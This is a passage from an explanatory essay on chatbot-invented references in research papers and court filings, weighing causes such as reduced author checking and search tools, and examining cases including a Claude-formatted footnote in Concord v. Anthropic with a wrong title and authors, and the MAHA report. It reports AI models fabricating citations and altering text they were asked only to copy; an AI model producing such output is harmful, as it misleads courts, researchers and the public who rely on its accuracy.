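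Growing chatbot use almost certainly explains part of the increase. The share of affected medical papers rose by about 65% between 2025 and early 2026, and the number of authors using chatbots for references could easily have grown that much in a year. Because publication takes time, most of the references in papers published in early 2026 were probably collected in 2025 or earlier, so the audits can't yet show what the 2026 models have changed. The court figures are more recent, which may be one reason they have started to fall.

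Authors may also be checking less. An author who has seen a chatbot give ten correct references has less reason to look up the eleventh, so a lower $f$ could itself raise $u$. Nobody has measured this, but it would fit the way invented references are spread thinly across many papers, since one fake among forty real references is easy to miss. The steepest rise began about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues think this delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research agents that produce citations automatically. If so, search tools contributed to the rise by making it easier to leave the whole bibliography to a machine. Their only evidence is the timing, and many other things changed in 2024.

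Free and fast chatbot variants may also be a cause, because at least one small audit found far more fabrication without reasoning than with it. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford writes that people without lawyers depend on "free or low-cost AI tools" (quoted in Willison, 2025). But the number of lawyers in the database has grown too, and most of them could presumably afford better tools. Vaquill found that 30 to 40 of the US entries involving lawyers name a product made for the legal profession.

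A cited title that matches no real work probably came from the model's weights, even if the chatbot had a search tool. Titles copied from search results normally belong to real works, although indexes occasionally list works that don't exist. The invented references therefore suggest that many chatbots didn't search, or didn't use what they found.

The names in invented references are weaker evidence that a chatbot answered from memory. Real researchers named in invented references on arXiv have on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. Models also tend to cite well-known work when they answer from memory. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote 274,000 references without retrieval, and about 90% of the ones that existed were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. But search engines favour well-known papers too,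 so this pattern doesn't rule out a search.

Both teams applied the same method to every year, so better detection can't explain the rise in papers. It may explain much of the rise in court cases. Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day to his database in September 2025 and five or six by December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By then, opposing lawyers and judges had learned to look for fake citations, and people who knew of the database could send him cases. Detection can also lower the count later, if lawyers who fear sanctions check their filings before submitting them.

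These data can't establish how much each cause contributed, because a published reference doesn't show how the chatbot produced it. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 466 list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". About 57 name ChatGPT or a GPT model, but the name alone isn't enough to determine which variant answered, whether it was in reasoning mode or whether it searched the web.

### Cases that contain clues about the chatbot's mode

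In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing Anthropic over its use of song lyrics to train Claude. In spring 2025, Anthropic's lawyers filed a statement by Olivia Chen, one of the company's data scientists, with a footnote that cited a statistics article. The link in the footnote worked, but no article had the title and authors listed.

The lawyer Ivana Dukanovic explained the error to the court in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). A colleague had found the article through Google, and Dukanovic had given Claude the link and asked for a formatted citation. The article is "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, but the footnote, as reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025), gives the title as "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" and the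 authors as Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel.

Fortune (2025) reported that the link, year, volume and page numbers were correct, but according to Dukanovic, the lawyers had corrected the volume and page numbers themselves. Claude got the journal, the year and the link right, and it had been given the link. The link ends in a DOI containing "00031305.2024", where the first part is the journal's registration number and the second is the year, so Claude could have worked out the journal and year without opening the page. It got the title and authors wrong, which it could have learned only from the page or from its training data.

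This suggests that Claude wrote the citation from memory and the link alone. It isn't proof, because the declaration has no information about whether web search was on or whether Claude tried to open the link. The publisher's site could also have blocked it. Claude introduced smaller errors into two other citations during the same formatting job, changing the title "Computing Necessary Sample Size" to "Sample Size Estimation". If the correct title was in the prompt, Claude altered text it only had to copy.

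The lawyers who checked the footnote read the linked article and confirmed that it supported Chen's statement, but didn't notice that the footnote gave the wrong title and authors. In *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers objected to the description "an honest citation mistake". The judge struck part of Chen's statement, according to Libertarian Guide's *Judge Strikes Part of Anthropic (Claude.AI) Expert's Declaration*.

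The second case is the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which a US government commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published in May 2025. The news outlet NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies cited in the report didn't exist. The White House called the problems "formatting issues" and published a corrected version. According to *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025), the corrected version replaced five of the seven with completely different references and two with real studies by the same authors.

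The Washington Post found the text "oaicite" in the web addresses of some of the report's references. ChatGPT users have reported seeing the same text in its answers, according to PolitiFact, so somebody almost certainly pasted references from ChatGPT into the report. The White House declined to say whether anyone had used AI.

Mediaite's *Experts Find 'Definitive' Proof AI Used in MAHA Report* describes the text as an identifier that ChatGPT generates when it refers to a source. It may be a citation marker that software should have replaced with a web address. If so, ChatGPT probably had a source in its context for the references that carry the marker, from a web search or an uploaded file. It's unclear from the news reports whether any of the seven invented studies carried it. If they did, ChatGPT invented references even with sources available; otherwise, it may have written them from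 memory, perhaps in a different conversation. Somebody with the first version of the report could check which footnotes have the marker.

A more recent British case points more directly to search. In October 2026, the High Court in London found that a senior prosecutor had relied on a nonexistent judgment, "R v J", when she decided to continue prosecuting a child. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) notes that the prosecution service had cited a fictitious case to that court before. *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. If that is right, the prosecutor may not have opened a chatbot, and the invented judgment may have appeared alongside ordinary search results.
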